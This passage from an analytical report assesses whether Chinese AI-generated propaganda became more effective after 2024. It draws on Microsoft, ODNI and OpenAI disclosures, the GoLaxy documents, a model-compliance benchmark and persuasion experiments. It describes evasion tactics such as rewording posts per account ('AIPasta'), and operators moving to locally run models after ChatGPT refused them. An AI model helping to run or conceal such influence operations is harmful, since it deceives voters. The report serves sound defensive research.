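On 23 October, MTAC published its own evidence on those races in Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024). It linked Spamouflage to China's Ministry of Public Security, a more specific attribution than it had given in April. It reported that the network had begun attacking Republican politicians in July and had stepped up its efforts in September. The politicians had all publicly denounced the Chinese government.

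The clearest attempt to affect a result targeted Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Spamouflage accounts started criticising her in late September, and by early October they were promoting her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson. They tagged celebrities, politicians and news outlets to attract attention, but the campaign received "virtually no authentic engagement". Other posts attacked Representative Barry Moore of Alabama for supporting Israel, often in antisemitic language. These drew somewhat more engagement from real users, though Microsoft gave no figures.

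About two dozen accounts accused Senator Marco Rubio of corruption, although his seat was not up for election that year. In mid-October a handful began accusing Texas Representative Michael McCaul of abusing his office for personal gain. China had sanctioned McCaul in 2023 after he visited Taiwan, which fits ODNI's explanation of how Beijing chose its targets.

MTAC doesn't mention AI in its account of these campaigns. This is some evidence that the campaigns didn't use it, because MTAC discusses Russian use of AI in detail in the same document and had been warning about Chinese AI content since the spring. But it doesn't prove that the operators made every post and picture by hand. AI-written text is much harder to recognise than a synthetic newsreader, and MTAC may not have tried to determine how each post was made.

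### Russia and Iran

ODNI judged in September that Russia, not China, had generated the most AI content related to the American election of any foreign state. The Russian content included text, images, audio and video, and it supported Trump and opposed Harris. Iranian actors used AI to help write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. Overall, the US intelligence agencies judged that AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

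The Russian cases allow a rough comparison of AI with older methods. An AI-enhanced video that made Harris appear to say Trump would not "even die with dignity" received tens of thousands of views on X after a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT shared it. A staged video, made without AI, in which a woman accused Harris of a hit-and-run received millions of impressions. These are single examples with different stories and distributors, and an impression is a looser measure than a view. Still, MTAC concluded, much as it had in April, that cruder techniques generally had far more reach.

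### What OpenAI could and could not see

AI companies can see what users ask their models to produce, so they have evidence about influence operations that outside researchers lack. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted four networks that year that generated at least some election content. One was Iranian, one was in Rwanda and one was the Israeli company. The fourth, which OpenAI called A2Z, concentrated on Azerbaijan and its neighbours but also produced comments about politics in the United States and several European countries. In its discussion of elections, OpenAI does not describe any of the four as Chinese.

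OpenAI placed all four in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The scale comes from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* describes Category Two as activity on several platforms without evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content. Most of the posts OpenAI identified had few or no likes, shares or comments, although real people occasionally replied to A2Z.

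OpenAI was able to catch users in China. It banned accounts that it believed belonged to SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based hacking group that had used ChatGPT for research and coding help while sending malicious emails to OpenAI staff. But OpenAI can observe only its own models, and other companies made the video tools that researchers identified in the Taiwan campaign. A review of ChatGPT accounts could therefore have missed most of the AI video in that campaign, which prompted Microsoft's forecast.

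The same caution applies to the lack of findings in South Korea and India. Journalists, fact-checkers or the platforms would probably have noticed a Chinese AI video that millions of voters watched, so the lack of findings is fairly good evidence that there wasn't one. But smaller efforts, such as a few hundred AI-written comments under Korean news stories, could easily have escaped notice. OpenAI caught other operators producing short comments of that kind.

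## Has Chinese AI content become more effective since, as Microsoft said it might?

Microsoft predicted that China's experiments with AI content would continue and "may prove effective down the line". The experiments did continue, but whether they have become more effective depends on what "effective" means. AI has probably made content cheaper for Chinese operators to produce, and it could make their accounts harder to detect. But in the cases OpenAI exposed in 2025 and 2026, hardly anyone outside the networks saw the content, and there is still no good evidence that it changed opinions or votes.

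### The GoLaxy files

The most ambitious Chinese plans for AI propaganda came to light in 2025 through 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. GoLaxy grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and sells software for monitoring and steering public opinion. Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Goldstein and Benson, made the files public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

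The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* gives the most alarming account, describing AI personas tailored to win the trust of particular people and already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States. GoLaxy also kept dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. Vanderbilt University (2025) was more guarded, saying the company had "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied the allegations to The New York Times. The dossiers show that the company collected information about these Americans, but not that it sent propaganda to them or their voters.

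In one of the files, a script for a briefing to the academy's leaders, GoLaxy's team claimed that several state bodies, including the Ministry of State Security and military units, already used parts of its "GoPro" propaganda system. The team had built several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, and could make them post, comment and repost in bulk. It also had software that rewrote an article into several versions with the same meaning. But the team called this only the first step of a long march and admitted that the system still fell short of what the state needed. The team had no dedicated state funding and was asking for more support, so it had a motive to exaggerate its achievements.

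The script also seems too old to test Microsoft's forecast. The team referred to Hong Kong's national security law as recent. Beijing imposed that law in June 2020, so the team probably wrote the script almost four years before the warning.

In *Outsourcing Influence*, a more recent paper on GoLaxy and its competitors, Ohlberg (2026) judges that fully autonomous systems are still largely in testing and that most products depend on human operators. The fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating fake people on Facebook and was short of money. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controls GoLaxy.

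### What operators did, and what they only planned

OpenAI's evidence is firmer, because its investigators could compare users' prompts with what appeared online. Its reports *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) together describe four campaigns that probably came from China.

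| Campaign | What the operators did | What they only planned or claimed | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine—emdash Line" (reported October 2025) | Posted AI-written text about the Philippine president, Vietnam, Hong Kong activists and, less often, US politics | A TikTok "challenge" that other users would join | Little or none; often the only replies came from the network itself |
| Against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi (February 2026) | Posted hashtags, videos and memes, some of them labelled as AI-generated | Help from Japanese influencers | At most four views for a YouTube video and 108 for a meme on the art site Pixiv |
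| "Data Center Bandwagon" (June 2026) | Posted AI-made comments and images on X blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills | Long-lived Facebook personas, supported by paid adverts | Little or none |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (June 2026) | Posted AI-made comments and cartoons on X attacking US trade and technology policy | An AI system for monitoring critics online | Little or none |

The campaign against Takaichi was unusual because it went ahead without ChatGPT. In mid-October 2025, after Takaichi criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on clearly the same operation. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, none of which seemed to come from its models. The user also claimed, though OpenAI could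 not confirm it, that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run privately.

If one model refuses a request, an operator can usually find another that is more likely to comply. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The share of responses in which a model neither repeated the claim nor made it more harmful ranged from 9.3 to 91 percent. DeepSeek's two models complied with 62 and 67 percent of the requests. Most of the Chinese models complied with requests to promote accurate criticism of China 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with requests to promote comparable harmless claims. The benchmark doesn't test whether anyone would see the posts or believe them.

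### Is the content cheaper?

Generative AI most clearly saves labor in foreign-language work. According to Ohlberg, Chinese companies have a limited supply of skilled staff who know foreign languages well enough, and generative AI makes them less dependent on such people. The "Tech and Tariffs" operators wrote their instructions in Chinese and received comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms.

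AI has not removed the need for people, however. The user linked to law enforcement described 300 operators in a single province and similar teams elsewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the groups it had banned, not only the Chinese ones, were mostly adding AI to their existing routines. Nobody outside these organisations knows what a post costs them, but AI has probably saved them money, because it took over translation and copywriting, which used to be slow and expensive.

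### Is it harder to detect?

Older networks were often easy to spot because they posted the same sentence from hundreds of accounts. AI can reword the sentence for each account, a technique that Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) call "AIPasta" in *Generative Propaganda*. The study, led from Microsoft's research arm, draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. One Indian influencer said that captions from ChatGPT varied enough to stop fact-checkers from noticing that a hashtag campaign was paid for. GoLaxy's rewriting software would do the same job. The study also cites an experiment in which people were more likely to see genuine agreement in reworded posts than in copied ones.

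AI can also remove language errors. Mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones have long helped Taiwanese investigators identify mainland authors, as they did with the "Secret History" e-book. Daepp and colleagues used interviews to explain how AI can help hide an operation, but they finished their fieldwork in June 2024, so their findings can't show whether Chinese operators have become better at hiding since.

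The operators OpenAI caught were not very skilled. The "Nine—emdash Line" accounts used stock photographs and default usernames, and shared images from earlier Chinese operations. OpenAI named the network partly for the em dashes in its posts, which many readers now take as a sign of ChatGPT. The operators themselves reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within the first few days.

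GoLaxy tried to avoid this by making each persona behave like one person, with a single device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone. Ohlberg points out that this approach makes coordination harder to detect but the operation harder to expand. Running a convincing account still takes time and care, even though AI can write a thousand comments in minutes.

This evidence is biased because it covers only the networks that have been exposed, which may be the clumsiest ones.

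### Does it reach more people?

The best figure on reach comes from the operators. In one update, the user linked to law enforcement recorded more than 50,000 posts by their unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or under 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. Officials usually have reason to make their results look good in such reports, and some of the shares may have come from the unit's own accounts.

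OpenAI placed "Nine—emdash Line" in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, the same category as the operations it had disrupted during the 2024 elections. It placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest, because the activity stayed on one platform. These ratings show no growth in reach since the American election, although four campaigns are too few to establish a trend.

A Russian case in the February report helps explain why better writing doesn't bring a larger audience. An operator used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827. The texts differed, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but OpenAI reasonably concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI.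 This fits what the specialist interviewed by CNN had said about distribution in 2024.

OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that anyone who judges Chinese operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point", because the aim is often to silence critics. The user linked to law enforcement described filing thousands of false complaints against a dissident called Hui Bo, whose X account was restricted when OpenAI checked. Some false complaints against other targets included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. An operation like this can succeed without any public audience. But Microsoft was writing about "swaying audiences", and the number of real people who see a post is a reasonable first measure of that.

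### The elections of 2025 and 2026

South Korea elected a president in June 2025. Taiwan held local elections in November 2026, the same month as the US midterms. None of the four campaigns OpenAI described was tied to the South Korean vote, and all three reports came out before the other two elections.

In December 2025, Taipei Times relayed a report by the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that GoLaxy's documents pointed to propaganda aimed at Taiwan's local elections and its 2028 presidential election. The report is evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show that GoLaxy carried it out or that any voter saw the propaganda.

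The two American campaigns from June 2026 involved both China and AI and dealt with subjects that mattered to voters in a midterm year. However, OpenAI did not describe either as an attempt to help or harm a candidate in the midterms. The data-centre posts linked to real news stories and repeated a complaint that many Americans already had. If that complaint later affects how people vote, that would not be evidence that the Chinese posts worked, especially since so few people saw them.

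Domestic campaigns used AI on a much larger scale. By one count, which Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 in "Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...", spending to promote such adverts in the midterms was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90 percent of the adverts. An American campaign can pay a platform or broadcaster to show its AI content to voters, while a covert foreign network has to build or buy an audience without being caught. That may be why the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators took an interest in Facebook adverts. Given the domestic spending, most voters who saw political AI content probably saw content made by Americans, though this doesn't prove that the American adverts persuaded anyone either.

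### Can it change minds?

AI can be persuasive when people pay attention to it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was the more persuasive debater 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. The odds of a participant moving towards the opponent's view were 81 percent higher than in a debate with a human who lacked the facts.

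Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a 51 percent increase would take a model from moving opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale to moving it by about 9. Personalising the argument had less effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, GoLaxy's detailed profiles of individuals may be less valuable than the company's plans imply.

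The results don't automatically apply to a covert network, because the participants were paid to take part and they read and replied to the arguments, whereas a voter scrolling through X can ignore a stranger's comment. Most of the Chinese content was also short posts and cartoons, not conversations. During an election, voters also hear from rival campaigns, journalists and friends. A shift on a survey scale may fade before polling day or be too small to change a vote.

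Reach also limits persuasion. The highest number of views that OpenAI found for a video in the campaign against Takaichi was four. Even if one viewer in ten changed their mind, which would be an extraordinary success, that video would be expected to persuade fewer than one person. The experiments are a better guide to what could happen if an operator found a large and attentive audience, for instance by running chatbots that people chose to talk to.

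### Would anyone notice an improvement?

Company reporting has continued, and OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August 2026. But if Chinese operators move to models they run on their own computers, OpenAI will no longer see their prompts. It saw the plan for the campaign against Takaichi because the user asked ChatGPT for help, and it learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the same user returned with a progress report to polish. OpenAI also has an interest in some of the cases it publishes. It depends on data centres, and the "Tech and Tariffs" network was connected to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT's security. That interest may affect which campaigns receive a special report, but it is no reason to doubt the posts OpenAI reproduced.

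Other sources of evidence have weakened. An October 2025 Lawfare podcast with the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta discussed how detection had become harder since social media companies cut back the teams that look for fake accounts. The US government has also reduced its efforts. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and that August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts to ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center. In 2024 ODNI regularly told the public what China was and wasn't doing. With fewer people looking, official silence about a later election is weaker evidence that China stayed out of it.
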